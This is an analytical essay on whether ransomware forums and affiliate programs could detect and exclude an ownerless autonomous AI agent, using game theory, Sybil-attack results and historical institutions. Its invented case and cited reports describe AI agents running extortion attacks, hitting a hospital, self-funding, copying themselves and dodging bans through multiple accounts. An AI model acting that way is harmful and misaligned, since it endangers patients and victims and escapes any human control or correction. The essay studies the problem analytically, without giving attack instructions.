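# Could criminal communities identify and exclude an autonomous AI agent that provokes crackdowns?

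## The question and the background it needs

Most criminals who extort companies over the internet work in loose partnerships. They meet on online forums, where they trade, recruit and settle disputes under pseudonyms. One of their main weapons is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. These communities have rules and expel people, often to protect themselves, because certain attacks provoke crackdowns (arrests, seizures, sanctions or hacking by a state) that hurt many criminals who had no part in the attack. The question is whether such a community could also identify and exclude an AI agent that no person owned or directed. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can plan and act over many steps.

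Suppose an autonomous AI agent joins a ransomware program in the spring. It pays the entry fee, replies to messages quickly and brings in four paying victims by August. In September it locks the computers of a hospital group, and ambulances have to drive to other cities. Within two weeks, police in several countries seize the program's servers and the savings of people who had no part in the attack. The program's administrators try to identify who was behind the account, using its chat logs and payment address. They trace its money but find only payments for rented servers and a language model, and no sign that anyone took a profit. They have no person to fine, threaten or expose, and the agent is still running and asking when the program will reopen.

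### How the trade divides the work

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace the modern cybercrime economy partly to customer support. Early hackers built their own tools, but later ones sold tools to people who did not know how to use them, and a side market developed in helping those buyers. Sellers eventually found they earned more by renting out the tools and support together, and different groups came to specialise in different steps of a crime.

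Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA) described in 2023, in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, what this looks like for ransomware. Simplified, an attack runs as follows:

1. An access broker collects ways into company networks, by buying stolen passwords in bulk or by scanning the internet for badly protected machines. The broker tests each one, works out how big and rich the company is, and resells the promising ones for thousands of dollars.
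2. Broker and buyer find each other on a forum, which also carries advertisements for malware, hosting and jobs.
3. A ransomware program lends out the ransomware itself. Its operator, the person or group in control of the software, runs a web portal where attackers order a copy with its own encryption keys. The portal often includes a chat system for negotiating with victims and a "leak site" for publishing stolen data.
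4. An affiliate, an outside attacker who has joined the program, uses the access to enter the network, steals data, locks the files and demands money. If the victim pays, affiliate and operator split the ransom.

In practice, one person may do several of these jobs, and some groups do nearly everything themselves. But the brokers' role seems to be growing. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that attackers entered through an earlier compromise in 30% of the cases where the security firm Mandiant recorded the entry method for its 2026 report, up from 15% a year before.

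Affiliates have gained bargaining power too. In 2023 the NCSC and NCA reported that the operator's cut had been about 45% "until recently" and was falling. Qilin, a leading program in 2025, leaves its affiliates 80–85%, according to *IOCTA 2026*, the yearly review of online crime by Europol, the EU police agency. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Some are closed groups of people who have probably worked together for years, and some recruit selectively. Others run public programs that almost anyone can join, which look easiest for an AI agent to enter.

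### Why one attack can hurt everyone else

The affiliate usually chooses the victim, but the program's name goes on the ransom note. The program's operator may not know about the attack. When an affiliate of the LockBit program attacked Royal Mail, the British postal company, LockBit denied responsibility until it had worked out which affiliate was behind it.

The best-known example of the damage is the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies across the US east coast. The FBI tied it to ransomware from a program called DarkSide. Law enforcement seized the cryptocurrency of the affiliate involved, and the NCSC and NCA report that DarkSide then collapsed as a brand. Major forums banned ransomware advertising that same month, which also affected people outside DarkSide.

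Harm also spreads through shared suppliers. In May 2025 Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinated, took down around 300 servers and 650 domains belonging to malware that gave many different criminals initial access to victims' machines. Europol does not link Endgame to any single outrage, so the operation is not evidence of provocation, but it shows how much of the trade police can disrupt at once when hundreds of attackers rent from the same few services.

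Criminal communities set red lines, which are limits on targets or conduct, usually to avoid state retaliation. The terms of service of many ransomware affiliate programs forbid attacks on hospitals and critical infrastructure. The NCSC and NCA interpret the enforcement of these terms as a response to risk, with operators weighing how much police attention an attack will draw. Some operators check the victim before they supply the ransomware, while others act afterwards by refusing the affiliate further copies. In both cases, the affiliate has often already broken into the network before the operator gets involved. Even a careful criminal can cross a red line by accident, because a supply chain may connect an ordinary software firm to a hospital. An AI agent that tried to obey the rules would have the same problem.

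### What makes an agent ownerless

To a criminal community, an AI system that can run whole attacks can be a new tool or a new threat actor. As a tool, it lets a smaller group of people, who still choose the targets, attack faster. As a threat actor, it keeps operating when no human can direct it, change it or switch it off, so it must find its own money and computers. It raises the problem of the invented case only as a threat actor, and even then there may still be a person who can be held responsible for what it does.

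An ownerless agent is one that no person or organisation directs or answers for. Among criminals, someone answers for an agent if they stand to lose a deposit held by a forum, their reputation, or the secrecy of their real name when it misbehaves.

| Kind of agent | Does a person direct it? | Does a person answer for it? | What can pressure on that person achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Yes | Yes | The person can restrain or stop it |
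| Agent with a hidden human controller | Yes | Only if someone finds the controller | The same, once found |
| Agent that has escaped its controller | Not any more | Yes, if the former controller is still within reach | Punishment for the person, while the agent carries on |
| Ownerless agent | No | No | Nothing, since there is no such person |

The known cases sit in the upper half of the table. The group behind the Aur0ra ransomware used AI agents as tools. It gave them stolen login details and let them work through victims' networks towards full administrator rights, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*. The security company Sysdig described a less obvious case in July 2026, in which an attacker it named JadePuffer used a language model to carry out an extortion attack from break-in to ransom note. But ITPro's *It's a marker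 of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports Sysdig's clarification that a human had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and picked the victim.

JadePuffer had a human controller, but the attack revealed little about that person. In *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, studied more than 600 of the agent's commands. Clark still could not tell whether a person had supplied the Bitcoin address in the ransom note or the model had made it up from its training data, because Clark could not see the agent's instructions and configuration. A forum administrator who sees only chat messages and payments would probably know less. To that administrator, an agent with no owner can look identical to one with a careful human controller.

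*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026), a study in property law, describes several ways an agent can come to have no owner. The record of ownership can get lost. An automated newsletter that collects its own subscriptions and pays its own bills would keep running after that happened. An agent can also create further agents that nobody asked for, or an owner can cut the link on purpose. Fagan's example of a motive for doing so is tax, but a criminal facing prison would have a stronger one.

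*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) adds the case of agents whose owners have died. It calls them "feral", like domestic animals gone wild. The paper is partly fiction, built around an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, but it draws on real systems. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and create successors. Such an agent stops when its wallet is empty and restarts if anyone adds funds. In the paper's final twist, an agent required to have a human owner hires people to help it fake one. Finding a person attached to an account would therefore not prove that the person controls it.

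*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence for an AI agent. At level 1, a sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by shutting down its process. At level 2, the agent holds its own funds, and its expected revenue at least covers its costs (E[R] ≥ C), including model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Its hosting company can still switch it off. At level 3, the agent copies itself onto new servers, and it persists if it creates working copies faster than others take them down. At level 4, it can also revise its own code and strategy when conditions change.

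An agent that pays its own way can still have an owner, though. Qu and colleagues expect that early self-funding agents will more likely share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer a kind of tax. Somebody would then be collecting money, and tracing it may identify them. The hypothetical account, whose profits went to nobody, is the harder and presumably rarer case.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues thought that earning a steady income was still a serious obstacle for autonomous AI agents. They cited the Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects, where the best agents had completed 2.5% to a professional standard. But that result dates from 2025, and they note that models are advancing rapidly and becoming much cheaper to run. Crime may also be an easier way to break even than honest freelancing. Qu and colleagues mention one system with reported running costs of about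 a dollar an hour. At that price, an affiliate's 80% share of a single $100,000 ransom would keep one copy running for about nine years, before subtracting the costs of buying access and laundering the money.

Hughes and colleagues are much more sceptical. They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, found little sign that AI had disrupted the trade, and called scenarios of AI breaking loose "effectively science fiction". The posts are good evidence of what ordinary forum members were doing up to early 2026, but weaker evidence of what one capable agent could do. The paper also came out before the reports on JadePuffer and Aur0ra.

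### Three tasks that do not come as a package

A community in the position of the invented program would have to do three things. First, it would have to recognise that an AI runs the account and that no person is directing it. Second, it would have to hold the agent to red lines before the attack on the hospital. Third, it would have to cut the agent off from forums, brokers, ransomware and payment services.

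Forum administrators can ban an account without suspecting that an AI runs it. They ban people routinely, and a single offence is often enough for a permanent ban, according to the security company ReliaQuest in *Why do users get banned from cybercriminal forums*. But a ban removes only the account. If the agent can open new accounts faster than administrators close them, it stays in the market, for much the same reason that a level 3 agent survives the loss of a server.

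Red lines can also bind an agent that nobody has recognised. An operator who checks every victim before releasing the software checks an AI affiliate's victims along with everyone else's. Some limits are written into the code. Europol notes that LockBit 5.0, released in September 2025, checks a machine's location to avoid Russian-language systems. But these limits last only as long as the agent depends on that operator's software. The NCSC and NCA point out that leaks have made the code of LockBit 3.0 and Conti, another ransomware brand, available to anyone, and that one seller listed the source code of a third, Dharma, for as little as $2,000. Expelling an agent could therefore free it from the only red lines that constrained it. Expulsion also might not protect the remaining members, because a government whose hospitals are down may not care whether the attacker still belonged to a forum.

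Recognizing that an agent has no owner might change very little. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an agent to the human behind it, from "thick" identity, which picks out the agent itself so that rewards and penalties can be aimed at it. An ownerless agent has no human for thin identification to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly argues that rules relying on an owner or guardian fail for an "orphan" AI, and that some sanction must then work on the AI directly. Administrators who correctly concluded that the hospital attacker was ownerless would have learned that their usual threats had no target, but they would still need a way to tell when the same agent came back under another name.

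Nobody has documented a forum or ransomware program dealing with an AI agent that has no owner, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of theory about cooperation and punishment, leaked records from criminal groups, past expulsions of human members, experiments on whether people can tell an AI from a person, and reports of attacks that AI agents largely carried out themselves.

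## What theory says about punishing members who have no fixed identity

A criminal whose partner runs off with the money cannot sue. Offline, the victim might turn to violence, but forum members rarely know each other's names or where they live. Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, describe the result as moral hazard: a seller who expects no punishment can take the payment and deliver nothing. Economists and political scientists have studied how medieval merchants, prisoners and online traders kept order under similar conditions. They were not writing about AI agents, but they explain what makes punishment work. The most important condition here is that punished members cannot return under a new identity.

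### Order without courts

The simplest restraint is repeated dealing. A broker who sells to the same affiliate every month will usually not cheat on one sale, because that would end all the later ones. Reputation also discourages brokers from cheating strangers, since a cheated buyer can complain in public and the broker may then lose other buyers. Administrators can also require a deposit and keep it if the member misbehaves. The heaviest penalty is exclusion, which cuts a member off from everyone on the forum at once.

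People in a small group can remember who cheated. *Covenants without the Sword* (Skarbek, 2016) compared how prisoners govern themselves in several countries and found that gossip and ostracism were enough in small prisons. California's prisoners relied on an informal "convict code" until the 1960s. But as the prison population grew from a few thousand in the 1940s to more than 170,000 in 2006, keeping track of everyone's standing became too hard, and gangs replaced the code. Cybercrime forums are often that large. Most of the 23 that Campobasso and colleagues studied had more than 50,000 registered members, and one had more than 5 million.

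Communities of that size need records. Greif, in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, discusses a model by the economists Milgrom, North and Weingast that resembles arbitration on a forum, where administrators judge complaints between members. In the model, each pair of traders meets only once, and a judge who cannot arrest anyone keeps them honest by listing traders who cheated and never made amends. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to look up the other side, and the judge hears complaints only from traders who paid. A trader who has cheated then prefers to compensate the victim, because otherwise the judge will warn every future partner, and those partners may cheat the offender without being listed themselves.

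Greif doubts that medieval fairs worked this way, partly because the judge would have had to know who everyone was. Merchants had no reliable identity papers, forgery was common, and a merchant could cheat anonymously by sending an agent. A peasant from the next village could also turn up once, take out a loan and disappear. A forum has the same weakness, and its members can disappear without having to travel.

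### Cheap pseudonyms

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a community whose members can freely take new names. Members meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. In every round, a fraction α of the members leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full record attached to every name.

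If members cannot change their names, a mild rule keeps almost everyone honest. Under this rule, members cheat anyone who broke it in the last round and cooperate with everyone else. The rule fails when members can freely change their names, because a member can cheat and then return under a new name as a newcomer, whom the others treat well.

The community could punish everyone by stopping all cooperation as soon as anyone cheats. In theory, this works even if members can freely take new names. But a single malicious member or honest mistake would then end cooperation for everyone, and in a large enough community someone makes a mistake in almost every round. If each of 1,000 members has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake in a given round, the chance of at least one mistake is already 63%.

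A convention that newcomers "pay their dues" does survive. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers have to accept it. This makes an old name with a clean record worth more than a new one, and a veteran who cheats and comes back under a new name is treated as a newcomer again. If a share α of members leaves each round, the community loses α/(2 − α) of the value of full cooperation. When α is 10%, the loss is about 5%, and veterans need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large community with free names and occasional mistakes. Forums would therefore have reason to distrust newcomers even if most were honest.

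Outside the model, dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention people who traded playing cards online, where the person without a reputation had to mail their card first, with no guarantee of getting one back. They add that a community has to punish honest mistakes, because cheats would otherwise claim to have made one. By that reasoning, an affiliate who crosses a red line by accident would have to be punished too.

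An entry fee is a simpler kind of dues, but it works badly when some members are much richer than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy members care about a given sum only a hundredth as much as poor members do. A fee high enough to restrain the wealthy keeps the poor out. Often the best available fee excludes some honest members and still fails to deter the richest. The hospital attacker in the invented case had already collected its share of four ransoms, so it could easily have paid to enter again.

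Friedman and Resnick's remedy is a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and then signs a new pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The member stays anonymous but can't escape a bad reputation by taking another pseudonym. Criminals would find the first step difficult, because they would have to prove who they are to someone who might be working with the police. An ownerless agent has no legal identity, so it would have to borrow or forge one. Forged documents are an ordinary product on several of the forums Campobasso and colleagues studied.

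### One actor behind many accounts

An expelled member can come back under a new name, and a member can also use many identities at the same time. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* gave the second practice its name and examined whether a network of computers could prevent it without a central authority to vouch for identities. The proofs concern computers that send each other messages, but they carry over well to a forum, where members also know each other only through messages.

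One defence is to give every applicant a task that requires a scarce resource, such as computing power or storage. Douceur showed that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can still pass as ten members. All applicants must also take the test at the same time, or an attacker can pass it, free the resources and repeatedly take it again under other names. An interview is a test of this kind, so a forum that interviews applicants one by one has no protection against someone who keeps reapplying under new names.

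Vouching by existing members does not solve the problem either. If three vouchers are enough to get in, an attacker who controls three accounts can admit any number of others. Even an attacker with the resources for only one account can exploit honest vouchers who do not coordinate, by presenting a different identity to each group of three. In a forum with 600 honest members, the attacker could gain up to 200 accounts this way. Douceur concluded that only a trusted authority can rule the attack out under realistic conditions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that such an authority has to check people manually or in person to ensure that each gets only one identity.

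The problem has probably been limited so far because a person can keep up only so many convincing characters, each of which takes hours of chat. A language model can hold many conversations at once, and its operating costs are mostly for computing. However, Douceur's results concern what an attacker can do in principle. In practice, a forum might settle for making each extra account expensive, and its protection would then depend on how much each one costs.

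### What it would take to deter an agent

Suppose a member of a ransomware program earns v = $10,000 a month, values a dollar next month at δ = 0.95 of a dollar today, and has deposited $5,000 with the program. Attacking a hospital would cross a red line and bring in $500,000. These numbers are invented to illustrate which penalties matter.

If the administrators expel the member for good, the member loses $9,500 for next month, $9,025 for the month after, and so on. These losses add up to vδ/(1 − δ) = $190,000, or $195,000 with the deposit. If the member can return under a new name after three months, only the first three monthly losses count, and the total, including the deposit, falls to about $32,000.

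A human member also risks prison. If the attack on the hospital adds a 5% chance of a prison sentence, and the member would pay $10 million to avoid that sentence, the attack adds an expected cost of $500,000.

| | Permanent exclusion | Return after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | $190,000 | $27,000 |
| Lost deposit | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected cost of prison | $500,000 | $500,000 |
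| **Total for a person** | **$695,000** | **$532,000** |
| **Total for an ownerless agent** | **$195,000** | **$32,000** |

The attack is unprofitable for the person in both cases, but the agent makes a profit of at least $305,000 in each. Most of what deters the person comes from the state, though, and the margin is small. If the chance of prison were 4% and the person could return after three months, the total would be $432,000 and the attack would be profitable for the person too.

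Could the administrators make up the difference with a longer wait or a larger deposit? A longer wait cannot do it alone, because even a permanent ban takes away only $190,000 of income. The deposit has to cover the rest:

| Time before the agent can return | Income lost | Deposit needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $27,000 | $473,000 |
| 1 year | $87,000 | $413,000 |
| 2 years | $135,000 | $365,000 |
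| Never | $190,000 | $310,000 |

Programs charge far less than $310,000. According to the security company Searchlight Cyber, LockBit's cheapest tier cost $777, compared with a more usual deposit of one bitcoin. A deposit of $310,000 would also attract the wrong members. To a newcomer who discounts future income at 5% a month, all the honest income from the account is worth about $200,000 today. A newcomer who meant to obey the rules would not lock up $310,000 to earn that, unless the program paid a high rate of interest, but one who planned to attack a hospital straight away would still come out $190,000 ahead. Friedman and Resnick found a milder form of this problem with entry fees.

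Multiple accounts weaken the penalty further. If the agent spreads its $10,000 a month over ten accounts and attacks the hospital from one of them, a permanent ban on that account costs it $19,000 in income and one deposit. The administrators would have to link the other nine accounts to the attack before they could take away the rest of its income and deposits.

### Making someone else answer for the agent

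Medieval merchants had a way to punish strangers they could not find, which Greif calls the community responsibility system. If a merchant from Pisa failed to repay a Florentine lender, the lender complained to the court in Florence. The court checked the claim and asked Pisa for compensation. If Pisa refused, Florence could seize the goods of any Pisan merchant in the city. Pisa usually had more to lose from a break in trade than from paying, so its own court had a reason to fine the merchant who had defaulted.

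Greif's model shows why holding a town responsible for its merchants' debts works where individual reputation fails. An old merchant on a last trip has no future trade to lose by cheating. Lenders can foresee this and refuse the loan. In the model, this removes the reason to repay earlier loans too, so the whole credit market collapses. But the town's younger merchants want to go on trading, so the town will punish an old merchant who cheats in order to protect their trade. Lenders also do not need to know borrowers personally, as long as they can tell which town a borrower comes from and the town can identify the borrower.

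There is good evidence that merchants used such a system. Of 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties from before 1300, 33 mention it. A charter from the early 1130s allowed Londoners to seize goods from a debtor's borough, village or county. In Leeds and Great Yarmouth, a member whose unpaid debt caused a neighbour to lose goods had to compensate the neighbour or be expelled and lose their property.

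Skarbek describes much the same arrangement in Californian prisons. Every prisoner has to affiliate with a group, and the group answers for its members' debts. If a member cannot pay, the gang may pay the debt, make the member work it off, or beat the member until the creditor is satisfied. Skarbek argues that such a system needs clear membership, members the group can watch, and a visible sign of who belongs to which group. California's gangs make membership permanent and divide along racial lines, which lets strangers see whom to hold responsible. They also turn some people away. Skarbek explains in *Why We Have Prison Gangs* that gangs do not want to be responsible for low-status prisoners, such as sex offenders.

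A ransomware program could copy this by requiring a human sponsor for each new member. Some programs already come close. RansomLook's *killsec3 — RaaS Rules*, a copy of one program's conditions, lists a guarantee from established partners as one way to gain admission. It is unclear whether a sponsor would give the administrators somebody to punish if the new member turned out to be an ownerless agent.

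Suppose the sponsor has an account like the one in the example, and after the attack on the hospital the administrators permanently expel both the agent and the sponsor and keep both deposits. Each loses $195,000, for a total of $390,000, which is less than the $500,000 ransom. Both would therefore gain if the agent paid the sponsor $200,000 in advance. But if the sponsor also faces a 5% chance of the same prison sentence, the sponsor's expected cost rises to $695,000, which is more than the agent could pay even with the whole ransom. So sponsorship can restore deterrence, provided that the sponsor is a real person who can be found.

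Requiring a sponsor's consent isn't enough, because the agent might attack without asking. Pisa could fine its merchants afterwards, and a gang can beat a member. A sponsor has no such hold over an agent unless the sponsor approves its targets, controls its servers or keeps its money. Without that control, the sponsor is in effect insuring others against the agent's attacks, and would charge for the risk. If there were a 10% chance that the agent would attack a hospital, a sponsor with $695,000 at stake would want at least $69,500 to vouch for it. Many would presumably refuse at any price the agent could pay, just as gangs refuse sex offenders. The rule might then exclude ownerless agents before they did anything, without anyone having to recognise them, though it would also shut out human newcomers who had no friends in the trade. If a sponsor did accept and kept real control, the agent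 would no longer be ownerless.

The weak point is again identity, because the sponsor may be another of the agent's own accounts, or a person the agent pays to play the part, as in Hu and Fangting's story. Even sincere partners may not know each other's real names, and so have none to give the administrators. *The Group Element of Cybercrime* (Nurse and Bada, 2019) cites reports that the members of the hacking group LulzSec never met in person and did not know each other's identities.

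The medieval system declined for a similar reason. As trade and towns grew in the thirteenth century, people who lived just outside an English town could pose as townsmen, cheat a foreign merchant and escape. Courts heard long disputes over whether a debtor, or the person sued in the debtor's place, belonged to the town.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Above all, the calculation assumes that the agent wants future income. An agent that someone set to disrupt as many hospitals as possible and then abandoned may want money only to pay for its next attack. Losing $190,000 of later earnings would matter to it only if it ran out of funds. It would treat the deposit as an ordinary expense, and no row of the table would apply. Such an agent resembles the malicious players in Friedman and Resnick's model, who like to see others suffer.

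The calculation also assumes that the agent understands the rules, foresees the penalty and compares the two sums. A language model might break a rule by mistake, or fail to connect a ban with what it did. Only experiments can show whether AI agents respond to penalties at all.

A monthly discount factor (δ) of 0.95 assumes that members are impatient, because it makes a dollar a year from now worth 54 cents. Part of that discount reflects the risk that the program will close, and members who expect it to close soon have little reason to protect their accounts. Criminals may also be impatient by temperament, since Skarbek cites research that offenders discount the future more heavily than other people do. An AI agent might not share that trait. If its δ were above about 0.98, permanent exclusion alone would cost it more than $500,000, and it would leave the hospital alone without any threat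 of prison. But greater patience strengthens deterrence only if the exclusion lasts. An agent that did not discount the future at all, and could return after three months, would lose just $35,000.

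## What theory says about who would bear the cost of exclusion

A program earns money from a good affiliate, so one that refuses the agent loses income. The agent can then apply to rival programs, and if it attacks a hospital under a rival's name, the program that refused it may still suffer in the crackdown. The calculations so far leave this out because they assume that the administrators want to stop the agent and that it has nowhere else to go.

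The agent could bring in considerable income. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, argues that ransomware groups do not lack potential victims. When the Cl0p group stole data relating to more than a thousand victims through a flaw in the MOVEit software, it apparently had trouble managing them all. RUSI concludes that AI tools for finding new ways into networks will change little. But if these groups lack labour, an agent that could negotiate with victims and sort stolen files around the clock would be a valuable affiliate.

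### Why each program may leave it to the others

Safety from crackdowns is roughly what economists call a public good, because it benefits even people who did nothing to provide it. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. A farmer who pays no dues to the farm lobby still gets the higher price, and one farmer's dues will almost never decide whether the tariff passes. This is a collective-action problem, because all would gain if all acted, but each gains by leaving the cost to others. In a group of ten identical members, a member who acts for the group bears the whole cost but gets only a tenth of the benefit.

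Suppose ten ransomware programs of equal size would each lose $200,000 to crackdowns if the agent carries on, and each would give up $50,000 in commission by refusing it. These figures are also invented. Suppose also that each refusal prevents a tenth of these losses, because the agent carries out fewer attacks. A refusal then saves the ten programs $200,000 in total, but the program that refuses gives up $50,000 and gets only $20,000 of the savings.

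| Other programs that refuse | Cost to a program that admits the agent | Cost to a program that refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $230,000 |
| Five | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| All nine | $20,000 | $50,000 |

Whatever the others do, a program is $30,000 better off admitting the agent. So no program refuses, and each loses $200,000, although each would lose only $50,000 if all refused.

That result holds for a single decision. If the programs faced the same choice every year, each could agree to refuse for as long as the others did. A program that broke the agreement would gain $30,000 in the first year, but lose $150,000 in the second if the others noticed and stopped refusing too. It would therefore lose money on average if the chance of their noticing were above one in five. Olson expects such bargaining in small groups, where each member's conduct visibly affects the others.

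But programs do not publish lists of their affiliates, and a program might admit the agent without realising it was an AI. The other programs would then have to tolerate the breach or give up the agreement over an honest mistake.

Real crackdowns also often spread the harm unevenly, unlike the one in the example. The DarkSide brand collapsed after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, while other programs carried on. If admitting the agent gave a program an extra 15% chance of losing servers and savings worth $200,000, the expected cost would be $30,000, enough to cancel the advantage. Programs are therefore more tempted to leave exclusion to others when police strike at the whole trade than when police can tell which program was responsible.

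### When one admission is enough

With some public goods, the group gets only as much as the member who contributes least provides, rather than the sum of all contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) calls these "weakest-link" goods. A dyke, for example, holds back water only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Exclusion works like this if an agent that nine programs have refused takes all its business to the tenth.

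The same figures can also describe a case in which only unanimous refusal prevents the harm. If the other nine programs refuse, a program loses $50,000 by refusing and $200,000 by admitting the agent, so it refuses. If at least one other program admits the agent, refusing costs $250,000 and admitting costs $200,000, so the program admits it too. Universal refusal and universal admission are therefore both stable, because no program would gain by changing its choice alone.

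A program's choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. Refusing is worthwhile if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that all nine others will refuse. If the nine decide independently, each has to be at least 86% likely to refuse to reach that threshold. In a trade with only three programs, 50% would be enough. With 120, roughly the number of active brands that Europol counted in 2025, the figure would be about 99%.

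Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found less free riding with weakest-link goods than with other kinds. The result is encouraging, but their players moved in sequence, whereas ransomware programs decide in private and cannot easily check what the others have done.

A program with little to lose can undo the agreement even if everyone can see what the others are doing. Suppose one of the ten is small and would lose only $20,000 in a crackdown. Refusing the agent would mean giving up $50,000 to avoid that loss, so it admits the agent whatever the others do. The other nine then stop refusing, since their refusals no longer prevent anything. The small program ends up $30,000 better off, while the other nine lose an extra $150,000 each, or $1.35 million in total.

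Any one of the nine could afford to pay the small program slightly more than $30,000 to refuse the agent. But leaked ransomware code is cheap, so other people could start programs just to collect the same payment, and five such payments would use up everything the payer stood to gain. The small program might also take the money and secretly admit the agent anyway.

Each example's realism depends on how easily the agent can move between communities. *Where is Dmitry going* (Allodi, Ricaldi and colleagues, 2024) describes a criminal underground of hundreds of forums, with users who migrate between them and communities emerging on the messaging platforms Telegram and Discord. In such a market, an agent refused by one community may often just move to another.

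An agent excluded from forums may find the alternatives worse, though. Allodi and colleagues collected about 1.1 million messages from 543 Telegram groups and channels and found only a small fraction of the mechanisms that forums use to build trust. They doubt that Telegram is a suitable place to sell advanced criminal tools to strangers. An agent left with only such places might carry out fewer attacks, so refusing to deal with it could do some good even if not everyone refused.

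### Who punishes the program that admits it

The nine could instead threaten the tenth. Forums could remove its advertisements, and access brokers could stop selling to its affiliates. In both examples, a penalty of just over $30,000 would be enough to change its decision. But anyone who imposes the penalty also loses business, and programs that take no part benefit just as much.

The second-order free-rider problem is that members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish (Price 2002). Punishing the members who don't punish only recreates the problem, because those who do it are again worse off than those who leave it to others.

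Suppose a boycott of the small program costs each participant $5,000 and works if at least six of the nine join. Joining changes the outcome only if exactly five others join, so a program that expects more or fewer would save $5,000 by staying out. But success is worth $150,000 to each of the nine, so even a one in 30 chance of changing the outcome is enough to justify joining. A cheap boycott might therefore succeed among ten programs, though among a hundred each program would usually have a smaller chance of changing the outcome.

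In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) examined whether groups can enforce agreements without an outside authority. In their experiments, eight people chose in each round how many tokens to invest in a shared resource. Each token they kept out earned a safe five cents. The shared resource paid more at first, but every extra token lowered the return for everyone, and a group that overused it could earn less than the safe option paid. Admitting the agent has a similar effect, because the program that admits it keeps the commission while everyone shares the harm.

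In some versions, players could talk, or pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. The table shows how groups did when each player had 25 tokens a round, which made overuse especially tempting.

| What players could do | Share of the greatest possible gain |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% |
| Fine each other | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled the improvement |
| Talk before each round | 62% |
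| Talk once, then fine each other | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Agree on their own limits and fines | 93% |

The last row covers the four of six groups that chose to adopt such an agreement. Their members broke it 4% of the time. The two groups that did not adopt one reached 56%.

Fines alone did little good. Some players who had been fined took revenge on those who had invested the least, whom they suspected of imposing the fines. A ransomware program facing a boycott might retaliate in the same way.

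Later experiments give still less support to fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) found that fines did not increase cooperation over a shared resource, while non-binding agreements did more to increase it. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) reports that fines usually raise contributions to public goods but bring little or no net gain, because they are costly and sometimes imposed on the wrong people.

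The players in Ostrom and colleagues' experiments talked face to face, in a fixed group of eight that nobody could rejoin under a new name. When they could fine each other, they could also see how much each player had invested. Rival programs have none of these advantages, although forum administrators can talk to each other.

Groups can also pay for punishment in advance. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), people played in groups of five and could each contribute €0.50 to a common project. They could also pay €0.50 towards a "police" before they knew whether anyone would free ride. Each payment added €1 to the fine for every player who had not contributed to the project.

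When this was the only punishment available, players rarely paid for it at first. After the experimenters extended the fines to players who contributed to the project but not to the police, most players paid for the police, and fewer free-rode on the project. But average earnings fell by about a third, because the police cost money even when there was nobody to punish. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders (2012)*, a modelling paper, likewise concludes that a punishment fund lasts only if people who do not pay into it are punished too.

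A forum can make such payments compulsory by charging members a fee and excluding those who don't pay, but no administrator has that power over rival forums.

### Few forums or many

Olson names two conditions that can make collective action possible. One is a small group. If the first example had three programs instead of ten, each refusal would remove a third of the harm and save the refusing program about $67,000, more than the $50,000 that refusing costs. With four programs, the saving would equal the cost, and with 120 it would be less than $1,700.

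The other condition is selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributed. Labour unions, for example, have often made membership a condition of employment. A shared blacklist could work similarly. Its operators can deny access to programs that never report anyone, even though they can't limit safety from crackdowns to the programs that helped provide it.

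A blacklist would also save effort, since one program's investigation could warn all the others. But this makes investigation a "best-shot" good, where only the best single effort counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer expected free riding to be greatest for goods of this type, and their experiments confirmed it. Each program may therefore wait for another to investigate. The list would also do little against an agent that changed its name, and forums do not always agree about whom to ban. They disagreed over LockBit, for example.

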